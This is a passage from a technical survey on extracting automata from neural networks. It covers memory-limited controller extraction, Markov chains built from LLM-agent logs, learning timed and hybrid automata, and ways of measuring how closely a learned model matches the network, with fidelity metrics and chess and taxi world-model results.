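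The other trains a second neural network with a discrete memory. Earlier methods of this kind rounded each hidden unit to a few values, which can produce a huge number of combinations. With three values for each of 32 units, there are already about 2 × 10¹⁵. Hudák and colleagues' network instead has one unit for each memory state. At every step it computes a vector p of scores for the next memory state and then

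y = softmax((p + g) / τ),

where softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, g is a vector of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature, y is a mixture of several memory states. As τ approaches 0, nearly all the weight moves to one state, which is a random draw with probabilities softmax(p). Since y changes smoothly with p at any positive temperature, gradient descent can train the network to reproduce the recorded actions while τ gradually falls.

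A program extracts the controller by feeding the trained network every combination of memory state and observation and recording the probabilities of the next action and memory state. With three memory states, the problem with 158,000 observations has about 474,000 combinations. ALERGIA converges to the right controller with enough data if the network's behaviour is finite-state. The discrete-memory network has no such guarantee but often did better in practice.

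The table compares both methods with SAYNT, a planner that searches for controllers directly. Higher values are better in every row. The last three rows show probabilities or rewards on the larger problems.

| Problem | States in model | SAYNT | Network, simulated | ALERGIA controller (memory states) | Discrete-memory controller (memory states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
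| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

SAYNT did well on the two small problems, where it could use its full knowledge of the model, but fell behind on the larger ones. Hudák and colleagues capped the discrete-memory controllers at three memory states in these experiments, and the controllers still achieved nearly the same value as the networks. This limit was chosen, so it does not show how much memory the networks use, and they may use more.

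Two policies can also earn the same reward by taking different actions, so the maze controllers with 20 and with three memory states may behave differently even though their values are almost the same. An engineer who wants to explain the network's decisions would have to compare the actions as well as the values.

### When the memory is too small

LEXPOP can also search for one controller that works in a whole family of models, such as models with obstacles in different places. It aims for a high value in the model where the controller does worst. After each extraction, a program finds that model for the current controller. LEXPOP adds the model to the training set, continues training the network and extracts a new controller.

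Choosing the worst model to train on mattered. On a drone problem, training on randomly chosen models instead was unstable, and the extracted controllers did much worse across the family of models than the network did on its training models.

| Problem | Models in family | RFPG | ALERGIA controller (memory states) | Discrete-memory controller (memory states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 (7.7) | 294.68 (2.8) |
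| avoid-large | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 (4.4) | −170.53 (8.8) |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10.0) |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 (10.1) | −86.86 (5.2) |

The values are worst-case results averaged over repeated runs, and the memory sizes are averages too. RFPG, an earlier method, improves a controller directly by gradient steps on the model. It did better on the small rover problem but clearly worse on the others. On the last two, it needed so much computation that Hudák and colleagues had to limit its controllers to one memory state, which partly explains its poor results there.

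On avoid-large, the network kept improving as training continued, and the extracted controller fell further behind. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues replaced the discrete memory in the second network with a continuous one and trained it on the same imitation task. This version matched the original policy, so the recordings and the training were good enough, and the limit on memory caused the gap.

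Memory may have mattered so much here partly because of the number of possible observations. When there are 158,000, the current one can carry a lot of information. Avoid-large has only 11, so the policy has to remember more, including clues about which of the 7,056 models it is in. Controllers for the large families were capped at ten memory states, and the drone controllers used all ten in every run. An engineer whose controller reaches the cap should raise it and extract again before concluding that the policy is hard to imitate.

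### What the exact value covers

As with the four-state controller, the exact value applies only to the extracted controller in the known model. The network may act differently after a history that is not in the million recorded steps.

Deploying the controller instead avoids this gap and lowers the score only slightly on network-5-10-8, where the discrete-memory controller scores −12.71 and the neural network about −12.56. The drop is larger on avoid-large, where the engineer has to choose between a better policy with an estimated value and a weaker one with an exact value.

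The method of Hudák and colleagues also needs a complete description of every state and transition, which a neural simulator doesn't provide. An engineer could learn an MDP from the simulator, for example with CASTLE, and evaluate the controller in that. The result would be exact for the controller in the learned MDP, but any gap in the data used to learn the MDP would affect it. The engineer can check the result with runs in the simulator, as ProbBBC does.

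### Logs of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models also produce trajectories, but their actions are commands and their observations are free text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the mapper. The model proposes categories for the actions and observations in a set of logs, merges categories with similar meanings, and then assigns a pair of categories to each step. ALERGIA learns a Markov chain from the resulting traces.

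The chain describes the agent and its environment together. An analyst can see which steps tend to follow each other and where the agent gets stuck in loops, but can't use the chain to predict what would happen if the agent chose differently. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest IOALERGIA for a model that separates the agent's actions from the environment's responses. Some related tools use each category as a state, but ATLAS can give one category several states if the behaviour after it depends on earlier steps.

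The researchers tried the method on a security-testing agent that worked on 12 practice machines, with 20 runs per machine and at most 20 steps per run. Two of the chains had 57 and 41 states. The researchers reduced each to seven states, one by keeping only the shortest paths to success and the other by removing unlikely transitions and merging loops. Such simplification can hide important steps. In the model with merged loops, a step that mattered for success also appeared inside a merged group of exploratory steps.

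The probabilities in these chains are rough because they come from only 20 runs. A chain with 57 states is estimated from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. Even if all 20 runs on a machine succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The merging test also has little data. If it used the Hoeffding bound with ε = 0.05, two nodes with ten visits each would merge unless their frequencies differed by at least 0.86.

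Another problem with the mapper is that the language model sees the whole run, including how it ended, when it assigns categories. It might therefore call a step promising because the agent later succeeded. The chain would then show that promising steps lead to success, although nobody could have recognised them as promising at the time. To monitor a running agent with such a chain, an engineer should assign each category using only the current and earlier steps.

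The chains contained usable information. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide a smaller language model, following the chain during each run and suggesting one step at a time. The model's success rate rose from 1 in 60 runs to 23 in 60. Written summaries of the chains helped less, with at most 13 successes in 60. The step-by-step guidance also detected repetition and dead ends, so the chain may not explain all of the improvement. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the chains to future work.

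### Latent world models

Some agents learn their own neural simulator. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), DreamerV3 predicts how a compressed internal state, called a latent state, changes after each action. It trains its policy on these predicted sequences instead of on images. Other parts of the network use the latent state to predict the image, the reward and the probability that the episode continues.

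No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have learned an automaton from such a latent world model. The idea is attractive because part of DreamerV3's latent state consists of discrete variables, which might serve as an alphabet. But the state also has a continuous recurrent part, so two moments with the same discrete values may have different futures. With 32 variables of 32 values each, the discrete part alone also has about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations.

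A learner would therefore still need a mapper. The mapper could use the agent's actions as inputs and output only whether the predicted reward is high and whether the episode is likely to end. Since part of the latent state is random, the learner would have to be able to learn MDPs.

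## Learning timed and hybrid automata

The automata described so far measure time by counting steps, so they need many states when a system has long delays. Suppose a neural simulator of a pump has a time step of 0.1 seconds. After the input "start", the pump takes 50 seconds to build up pressure, and then the simulator outputs "ready". Another "start" during the delay restarts it. A Mealy machine that reads one symbol per step, either "start" or "wait", needs a separate state for each number of remaining steps, so this delay alone requires 500 states, and two independent pumps require about 250,000.

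As with the alarm of the 21-level tank, random tests are unlikely to find the delay, because the machine reaches "ready" only after 500 "wait" symbols in a row. A longer sampling period makes the machine smaller but less exact. With a period of 10 seconds, five waiting states are enough, but a delay of 41 seconds looks the same as one of 50. A model with a clock needs two states and one number, the length of the delay.

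### Timed automata, timers and hybrid automata

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. *Learning Deterministic Multi-Clock Timed Automata* (Teng, Zhang and An, 2024) defines it as a tuple (Σ, L, l₀, F, C, Δ), where Σ is the alphabet, L is the finite set of locations, l₀ is the start location, F is the set of accepting locations, C is the set of clocks, and Δ is the set of transitions. A transition (l, σ, φ, B, l′) leads from l to l′ on the event σ if the clocks satisfy the guard φ, and it resets the clocks in B to zero. For the pump, the event "start" leads from "idle" to "starting" and resets the clock x, and the event "ready" leads back to "idle" with the guard x = 50.

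*Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Bruyère, Garhewal et al., 2024) uses timers that count down. A Mealy machine with timers is a tuple (X, Q, q₀, χ, δ), where X is the set of timers, Q is the set of states, q₀ is the start state, and χ lists the timers running in each state. For each state and each input or timeout, δ gives the next state, an output and at most one timer to start. For the pump, "start" outputs "ok" and sets a timer to 50, and the timeout outputs "ready". These machines have no guards. They suit delays that end in a visible event, but not a button that silently stops working after five seconds.

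A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, and in each mode its continuous variables follow a different equation. A guard determines when the automaton may change mode, and a reset can change the variables at that moment. For example, a thermostat might have two modes, with T as the temperature now and T′ as the temperature one minute later:

- heating: T′ = 0.9T + 3, until T is at least 22
- cooling: T′ = 0.9T + 1, until T is at most 18

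Textbooks usually describe the continuous dynamics of a hybrid automaton with differential equations, but a simulator with a fixed time step produces difference equations. Timed automata are the special case of hybrid automata in which every variable is a clock.

### Resets that the learner cannot observe

A timed query specifies delays as well as symbols, as in "wait 3 seconds, a, wait 4 seconds, b". On a neural simulator, waiting means running the network on a neutral input for the corresponding number of steps.

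Suppose a system accepts event b when event a occurs at 3 seconds and b follows 4 seconds later, but rejects b when it follows only 1 second after a. The system may require enough time since a, meaning a resets a clock, or enough time since the start, meaning a resets nothing. A query with a at 6 seconds and b 1 second later can distinguish these two explanations, but the number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of clocks and events. With two clocks and ten events, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of resets.

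In Teng and colleagues' method, the learner makes guesses and keeps a separate observation table for every combination of them. It works on the tables with the fewest guesses first, because a wrong guess could otherwise occupy it forever. The learner has to know the number of clocks in advance. If its queries are answered correctly, it always ends with a correct automaton, but the complexity is exponential.

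For an automaton with two locations, two clocks and no constant above 3, the learner made 763,145 membership queries and 272,734 equivalence queries. That many equivalence queries rule out the method for a neural network, where tests have to replace each one. With the error and confidence parameters in Angluin's formula both set to 0.0005, checking the last hypothesis alone would take about 378 million tests.

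Learning is much easier if the teacher reveals the clock resets. In one example, Teng and colleagues' learner found an automaton with eight locations and two clocks, while another learner without this information needed 25 locations and seven clocks. A neural network used as the teacher can't provide this information, because it need not contain anything that corresponds to a clock.

### Replacing a symbolic query with a few runs

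The competing method was LearnTA, which Waga (2023) presents in *Active Learning of Deterministic Timed Automata with Myhill-Nerode Style Characterization*. It uses symbolic queries to infer the number of clocks and their resets. Each query covers a set of timings and returns the condition under which the system accepts them.

Suppose event a occurs less than one time unit after the start, and event b less than one time unit after a. If all guards compare clocks with whole numbers, all that matters about the two delays is whether their sum is less than, equal to or greater than one. Three ordinary queries, with delays of 0.3 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.7 and 0.7, are therefore enough to answer the symbolic query.

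For M delays, the number of cases is at most

(2I + 1)^(M(M+1)/2),

where I is the width of the widest range that the query allows for any sum of consecutive delays. In LearnTA, I is at most 2. For five delays the bound is about 30 billion, although many of these cases contradict each other and need no run.

Waga also had to adapt the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the pump, 20.3 and 20.4 seconds after "start" are different situations, because after another 29.6 seconds the pump has produced "ready" only in the second. Comparing individual timed words therefore gives infinitely many classes. LearnTA instead compares sets of timed words and looks for an equation between their delays. For example, "start" and "start, start" lead to equivalent situations if the same time has passed since the last "start" in each. This equation also implies that the second "start" resets the clock. Waga proves that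 a timed language has a deterministic timed automaton exactly when it has finitely many classes of this kind.

These methods assume that every threshold is a whole number of some known time unit. A trained network may have learned a delay of 49.7 seconds, so a unit of 50 seconds, or even one second, could give wrong answers. The simulator's own time step is a safe unit, but it turns the pump's delay into a constant of 500. Teng and colleagues cite a bound on the number of clock regions, the groups of clock values that no guard can tell apart:

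|C|! · 2^|C| · ∏(2κ(c) + 2),

where κ(c) is the largest constant that any guard compares with clock c. For two clocks with constants of 500, the bound is about 8 million, compared with 128 if both constants are 1.

When Teng and colleagues raised the largest constant in a two-location automaton from 3 to 30, LearnTA's membership queries rose from 1,189 to 793,983. With four locations and a constant of 50, neither LearnTA nor their own learner finished within 90 minutes. Teng and colleagues conclude that both learners need improvement before practical use.

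### Finding the cause of a timeout

Timers avoid much of this work, because the learner can read the length of a delay from the time of the timeout and only has to find out which earlier event started the timer. Suppose inputs at 0.5 and 1.5 seconds lead to a timeout at 2.5. The first input may have started a 2-second timer, or the second may have started a 1-second timer. The learner repeats the run with the second input at 1.6 seconds. The timeout moves to 2.6 if the second input started the timer and stays at 2.5 if the first did. Bruyère and colleagues call this "wiggling".

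Their algorithm extends L#. Besides output and equivalence queries, it uses wait queries, which return each timer that can expire next, its length and the transition that started it. The learner can answer each of these queries with a few ordinary runs, provided that it can always choose delays so that no two timers expire together. The number of symbolic queries grows polynomially with the number of states but factorially with the number of timers.

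The table compares this algorithm with LearnTA on the same systems. For machines with one timer, one run answers each output or wait query.

| System | LearnTA, membership queries | LearnTA, equivalence queries | States with timers | Output and wait queries | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3,057 | 7 | 4 | 23 | 2 |
| Train | 13,487 | 8 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| Car alarm | 66,067 | 17 | 8 | 149 | 3 |
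| Particle counter | 245,134 | 23 | 8 | 258 | 4 |
| TCP | 11,300 | 15 | 11 | 489 | 8 |
| FDDI, one station | 118,193 | 8 | 9 | 52 | 1 |

The last system, a network protocol, has two timers, and its 52 queries need at most 1,282 runs. Bruyère and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, since the two kinds of model use different numbers of states for the same system. LearnTA also learns a larger class of systems with less prior knowledge. A learner that assumes a single clock needed only 10,390 membership queries for the particle counter. But LearnTA learned a two-station version of FDDI, with 16 locations and seven clocks, using almost 10 million membership queries in 50 minutes. Bruyère and colleagues' program can't yet handle that version.

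A learner with timers could easily learn the pump if the simulator always waited exactly 50 seconds. But a recurrent network might wait 49.8 seconds after one history and 50.3 after another. An exact learner would treat these as different timers and add states to explain them. Before learning, an engineer could measure the same delay after several histories and round the results if they differ only slightly.

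### One automaton for each component

Two independent pumps can be modelled separately. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, learn a timed automaton for each component of a system, although the learner can run only the complete system. Each component has one clock, which restarts whenever the component takes part in an action, and some actions involve several components. The engineer must specify the number of components and which actions each one takes part in.

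Each component has its own learner, and an adapter translates the learners' queries into queries about the whole system. To check whether one component allows a sequence, the adapter builds a run in which all the others do only what they are known to allow. If the system rejects that run, the component being checked does not allow the sequence. Sometimes the adapter can't build such a run and returns "unknown".

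Chen and colleagues compared their method with two learners that build a single automaton. One uses a classification tree, and the other is the version of Teng and colleagues' learner that receives the resets. The 240 random systems had two to four components with two or three locations each, and the time limit was five minutes. The query counts are averages over the 85 systems that all three methods solved.

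| | Compositional | Classification tree | Observation table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random systems solved | 213 | 175 | 89 |
| Case studies solved (of 6) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Equivalence queries | 14.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Membership queries | 367.7 | 435.2 | 214.6 |

The advantage was largest for systems with many components, such as a case study with nine, which the compositional method learned in 40 seconds. On another case study, the method took 470 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the classification tree. It is also not guaranteed to terminate, because the adapter sometimes attributes an error to the wrong component and the learner has to backtrack. The learner backtracked in 112 of the 213 successful runs.

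If the method terminates with correct answers, the network of automata matches the whole system, but the individual automata may differ from the real components. For neural networks, the method's main assumption is also doubtful. A single network trained to simulate two pumps may have learned connections between them that the real pumps lack, in which case no pair of separate automata matches it exactly.

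### Learning a thermostat from its trace

Clocks and timers describe when something happens, but not how a temperature changes in between. To learn a hybrid automaton, a program can start from a recorded trace and recover the modes one step at a time. The thermostat above, starting at 18 degrees with the heater on, produces these temperatures, one per minute:

18.00, 19.20, 20.28, 21.25, 22.13, 20.91, 19.82, 18.84, 17.96, 19.16, 20.24, 21.22, 22.10, 20.89

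The learner first looks for switching points. While the thermostat stays in one mode, each change is about 0.9 times the previous one. After a rise of 0.88, the next change should be a rise of about 0.79, but the temperature falls by 1.22, so the learner marks a switch at minute 4. It finds two more at minutes 8 and 12. It then fits an equation to each complete segment by least squares.

| Minutes | Changes | Fitted equation |
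|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | +1.20, +1.08, +0.97, +0.88 | T′ = 0.901T + 2.98 |
| 4 to 8 | −1.22, −1.09, −0.98, −0.88 | T′ = 0.897T + 1.06 |
| 8 to 12 | +1.20, +1.08, +0.98, +0.88 | T′ = 0.902T + 2.95 |

A small error in a switching point can ruin the fit. If the learner marks the first switch one minute late, the first segment includes the fall from 22.13 to 20.91, and the fitted equation becomes T′ = 0.53T + 10.02. A room that follows this equation settles at 21.4 degrees, so it would never get warm enough for the heater to switch off. Noise can also make the learner detect a switch where none occurred, and a mode that lasts less than one sampling period may leave no segment.

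The wrong type of equation can be harder to notice. A constant rise of 1.03 degrees per minute matches the first segment to within about 0.2 degrees. But if the heater were stuck on for 30 minutes, this model would predict 49 degrees, while the real temperature would be 29.5.

The third step groups segments into modes. At 20 degrees, the three equations predict 21.00, 19.00 and 21.00, so the first and third segments belong to the same mode. Too strict a tolerance would make the learner split the heating data into two modes because 2.98 differs from 2.95, while too loose a tolerance would make it merge heating and cooling into one mode whose predictions fall between the two.

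To infer the guards, the learner compares the temperatures at which the mode changed with those at which it didn't, much as MELA separates input values into intervals. The heater stayed on at 21.25 and switched off at 22.10, so the upper threshold lies between these values. The lower one is between 17.96 and 18.84. Without further evidence, the learner might take the midpoints, 21.68 and 18.40. The trace also fits a different rule, in which the thermostat switches every four minutes regardless of the temperature.

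One more run can distinguish these explanations. If heating starts at 20 degrees, the temperature rises through 21.00 and 21.90, and the real thermostat switches the heating off at 22.71. The learned threshold of 21.68 would switch it off at 21.90, and the four-minute rule would switch it off at 23.44.

The last part to identify is the reset. Here the new mode's equation fits the temperature after each switch without a jump, so the reset leaves the temperature unchanged. If switching instead opened a valve and the temperature dropped instantly, a learner that doesn't allow for jumps would treat the drop as part of the cooling and fit the wrong equation.

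A neural simulator may not have such clean modes. Close to the threshold, a network could predict a value between those given by the two equations. For example, after 22 degrees, heating gives 22.8 and cooling gives 20.8, but the network might predict 21.8. The learner might wrongly infer a third mode from these intermediate predictions.

### Using an automaton to choose training runs

In 2019, Aichernig and colleagues used automata learning to train a network rather than to analyse one. Their hybrid system was the two-truck simulation described earlier. Random driving rarely comes close to a crash, so a network that learns from random runs is trained on few examples of the behaviour that matters most.

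The researchers learned a Mealy machine from the simulation, and a test generator used this machine to find command sequences that lead towards crashes. The generator ran these sequences on the simulation and recorded the real-valued distance, speeds and orientation every 250 milliseconds. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the recordings. Its classification error for crashes was five times smaller than that of networks trained on random runs. It also reached a similar F1 score, which combines missed crashes and false alarms, with up to a thousand times fewer training samples.

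The automaton didn't have to be correct for this purpose, because every training example came from the simulation. But a network trained this way can have the same gaps as the automaton, because its training data includes only the mapper's six commands.

### Evidence from neural networks

None of the experiments with the four timed learners used a neural simulator or controller. Bruyère and colleagues mention AI systems built from training data as a reason to learn models, but the benchmarks in all four papers are protocols, devices and artificial machines. In each paper, a program answered the equivalence queries exactly by comparing the hypothesis with the known target. Bruyère and colleagues say they don't yet have a timed conformance test to replace this comparison. The query counts above therefore leave out the testing that would probably account for most of the work on a neural network.

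Aichernig and colleagues worked with a network, but they learned their automaton from a conventional simulation. An engineer who wants a timed model of a neural simulator should treat learning one as an experiment, and could start with a delay whose length is easy to check by hand.

### When the richer model is harder to check

A timed automaton has infinitely many possible clock values but only finitely many clock regions, so a model checker can always decide whether the automaton can reach a given location. Machines with timers are a subclass of timed automata, so existing tools such as UPPAAL can check them too.

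Hybrid automata lack this guarantee, and Aichernig and colleagues note that most verification problems for hybrid systems are undecidable. They are undecidable because a continuous variable can store an unlimited amount of information. For example, it can represent the whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation. An algorithm that could always decide whether a hybrid automaton reaches a given mode could therefore decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

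Individual cases can still be easy. The real thermostat heats only below 22 degrees, so one more minute of heating takes it to less than 0.9 · 22 + 3 = 22.8. The same calculation for the learned automaton, with its threshold of 21.68, gives about 22.5. A program could therefore correctly prove that the learned thermostat never exceeds 22.6 degrees. This bound does not hold for the real thermostat, which reaches 22.71 in the run that starts at 20, because the learned guard is wrong.

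For larger systems, tools usually limit the number of steps or compute a range that contains all reachable values. If the range includes an unsafe value, the system may still be safe. An engineer can also use a simpler model. Once the thermostat has switched for the first time, every heating or cooling phase lasts four or five minutes. A timed automaton with two locations and one clock can represent this. A model checker can then decide whether the heater ever runs for more than five minutes without a break, but it can't check any property of the temperature, because the automaton doesn't include it.

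## Measuring the match and stating what is unverified

As the thermostat example showed, a correct proof about a learned automaton may not hold for the system behind it. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer has to measure how closely the automaton matches the network and state which behaviour the tests have not covered. A single percentage is not enough, because it depends on what counts as a match and on which inputs the engineer tries.

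### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the automaton reproduces the network's behaviour, and accuracy is how well either of them performs the task. *MEME* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) reports the two separately. Its method groups a recurrent network's hidden vectors into a few clusters and trains a small classifier for each cluster to predict the next one. One network predicted whether a room was occupied from light, temperature and other sensor readings. It was right in 96.1% of cases and the extracted model in 95.8%, but they gave the same answer in only 95.9%.

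Only two answers are possible, so whenever the network and the model disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If all three figures come from the same test data, the model reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes. An engineer who studied the model to find those mistakes would miss the other half, even though the two accuracies are almost equal.

### One automaton, several scores

The choice of test inputs can matter even more. Suppose a learner has found all three states of the original heated tank but got one transition wrong. Heating at 40 degrees sounds the alarm and leaves the real tank at 40, while the learned automaton sounds the alarm and moves to 30. The table compares the two on different test words, counting a word as a match if all its outputs agree.

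| Test words | Matching words | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a policy that always cools at 40 degrees | 100% | 100% |
| Uniformly random words of 5 symbols | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| Uniformly random words of 10 symbols | 67.3% | 95.7% |
| Uniformly random words of 20 symbols | 37.9% | 94.6% |
| Conformance suite (chh, hchh, hhchh, hhhhh) | 75% | 94.1% |

All these figures are correct. The policy never uses the wrong transition, so its runs can't reveal the error. Longer random words reveal it more often. One of the four words in the conformance suite failed, which proves that the automaton is wrong. The suite's 75% pass rate can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the suite is not a random sample.

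A model checker would prove that this automaton never sounds the alarm twice in succession, but the real tank does so on the word hhhh. Agreement per output looks reassuring in every row despite this error.

Whole-word agreement is the stricter measure, but it counts a word with one wrong output the same as a word with ten. For an automaton that only accepts or rejects words, agreement usually covers only the final answer, so it misses differences on prefixes unless the engineer tests those too.

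### Errors in one direction

Many safety properties forbid some event, such as an alarm. Khmelnitsky and colleagues test in one direction only because, for these properties, behaviour missing from the automaton is more dangerous than added behaviour.

An engineer can report the two directions as recall and precision. Recall is the share of the network's alarms that the automaton also gives, and precision is the share of the automaton's alarms that the network also gives. In the tank example, every disagreement is an alarm that the automaton misses, so when both run the same words, the disagreements lower recall but leave precision perfect.

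Kazhdan and colleagues' second network predicted whether hospital patients would die. The extracted model that used decision trees agreed with the network in 87.5% of cases. Its precision was 0.96 but its recall was 0.81, so it missed about 19% of the network's positive predictions, which readers could not tell from the agreement rate alone.

Recall alone can be misleading, because an automaton that always raises the alarm has a recall of 1 but is useless. Both measures also depend on the test distribution, as overall agreement does.

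### Comparing probabilities

If the outputs are random, two runs can differ even when the model is perfect, so the engineer has to compare distributions. One common measure is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |p(o) − q(o)|,

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to output o. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of outputs. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(o) ln(p(o)/q(o)).

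Suppose the network crashes with probability 0.001 at each step and the automaton never crashes. The total variation distance per step is only 0.001. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the network's probabilities come first, because the automaton gives a crash zero probability. If the automaton's probabilities come first, the divergence is about 0.001. An engineer worried about missing behaviour should therefore put the network's probabilities first and report zero probabilities separately.

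Small differences at each step can also produce very different runs. *SemanticFold* (2026) compares language models with compressed versions of themselves. For one model, the first token matched on 31 of 50 prompts, but the complete output matched on only 9. The study concludes that likelihood, task accuracy and closeness of output distributions cannot be substituted for one another.

It also compares two ways of running the same compressed model, with and without stored intermediate results. The two gave the same first token for all 100 prompts but the same complete 16-token output for only 85. Before measuring an automaton's fidelity, an engineer should check how often different ways of running the network give the same output.

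The most direct measure of the match for a probabilistic property is the gap between the probability computed on the automaton and the frequency observed in the network. Suppose the automaton gives a crash probability of 1.0% under some strategy, and the network crashes in 130 of 10,000 runs (1.3%) under the same strategy. The 95% interval for the network's crash probability is roughly 1.1% to 1.5%, so the automaton's figure is too low.

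A small gap doesn't show that the automaton is right in detail, because it may overestimate the likelihood of one route to a crash and underestimate that of another by the same amount. The comparison also covers only one strategy. Each predicted violation still needs to be replayed on the network, as FalCAuN's spurious ones did.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the engineer runs 10,000 independent tests and finds no disagreement. If the true probability of a disagreement is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

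p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

A common shortcut for calculating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs. The bound still allows about 300 disagreements per million runs. The engineer would need about three million clean runs to reduce it to one per million.

As with Angluin's formula, the tests must be fresh. The runs must also be independent. Steps within a run depend on each other, so 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps do not count as ten million tests.

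Error rates per step need a further calculation. If each step has an independent error probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

For a 95% chance of a completely correct run, the error rate would have to be about 0.00005 per step.

Errors are rarely independent. An average of one error per 1,000 steps could mean that every 1,000-step run contains one error, or that one run in a thousand is wrong at every step. The share of faulty runs can therefore range from 0.1% to 100%. Only results for complete runs can distinguish these cases, so an engineer should report them along with the per-step average.

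### Compression and distinction

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed two measures that test states instead of single outputs. They assume a known DFA describes the true world, such as the street map in their taxi experiment, and compare a generative model with it. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 for the taxi rides.

The measures use the boundary between two histories, which is the set of shortest continuations accepted after the first history but not after the second.

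- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state of the DFA. The true boundary is empty, so the model passes only if its own boundary is empty too. The score is the share of passes.
- Distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really does separate the two states.

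The table below gives the original results for three training sets of taxi rides. The last column shows the share of routes that were valid when a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 75% of the time.

| Training rides | Valid next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
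| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The next-turn test did not distinguish the three models, but the new measures and the detours did. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that an Othello model trained on synthetic games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did badly. GPT-4 solved all their fully specified seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on compression.

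The same measures can compare a network with an automaton learned from it, with the automaton taking the place of the true DFA. If the automaton was learned from error-free queries, its states already differ in the network, as Weiss and colleagues point out, so compression is the more informative check. In the faulty tank automaton, h and hhh lead to the same state, but one more heating step gives "ok" after h and "alarm" after hhh, which exposes the error.

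Compression is a demanding score because a pair of histories fails if even one continuation differs. If an engineer tries 30 continuations for each pair, and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing a difference, only about 55% of the pairs (0.98^30) will pass. A score near 0.5 can therefore come from frequent small errors or from a model that confuses half of its states.

### Later work on the taxi models

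In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the random walks, making six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary next-token training now reached a compression score of 0.65. Their method, which also trains the network to predict its next hidden state, reached 0.71. All four methods they compared scored 100% on next turns.

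The methods ranked differently on different measures. One method had a compression score of only 0.32 but completed 87% of routes with detours, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the original random-walk model and found a faithful map of Manhattan. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations, and when they changed it there, the next turn changed accordingly. Most illegal turns occurred when the signal for the current position weakened and the signals for other intersections interfered with it.

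In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, both histories led to the correct internal position, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuation, which changes how the compression score should be interpreted. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

The strange streets that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed are therefore poor evidence about the map inside the neural network, though they reflect real errors in its output. An automaton learned by queries describes the network's outputs, so it would have to reproduce those errors. Engineers who report a compression score should also report the length of the continuations, since the same histories can score almost 1 or close to 0 depending on that length.

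Other recent studies use different measures. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asks a model to write down the chess position after a series of moves, then compares the move sequences that are legal from the predicted position with those legal from the true one. This measure gives credit for a nearly correct position, but it takes a lot of computation and its result depends on the chosen sequence length. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines probes of internal activations with a test of whether planners can tell valid actions from invalid ones.

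### Test sequences that look for failure

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and checked whether their moves were always legal. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

The researchers then let each model play Black from 1,000 openings taken from its training data, and chose White's moves in several ways. For two of the models, the table gives the share of games in which the model made an illegal move.

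| White's moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preferred legal move | 17% | 29% |
| Random legal move | 67% | 11% |
| Move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% | about 39% |

The first model looks better than the second when White plays the model's preferred moves, but worse when White plays at random. Neither way of generating test sequences can reliably replace a search for errors. The second model's apparent strength also depended on familiar openings. After 60 random opening moves, the search made it play an illegal move in 86% of games.

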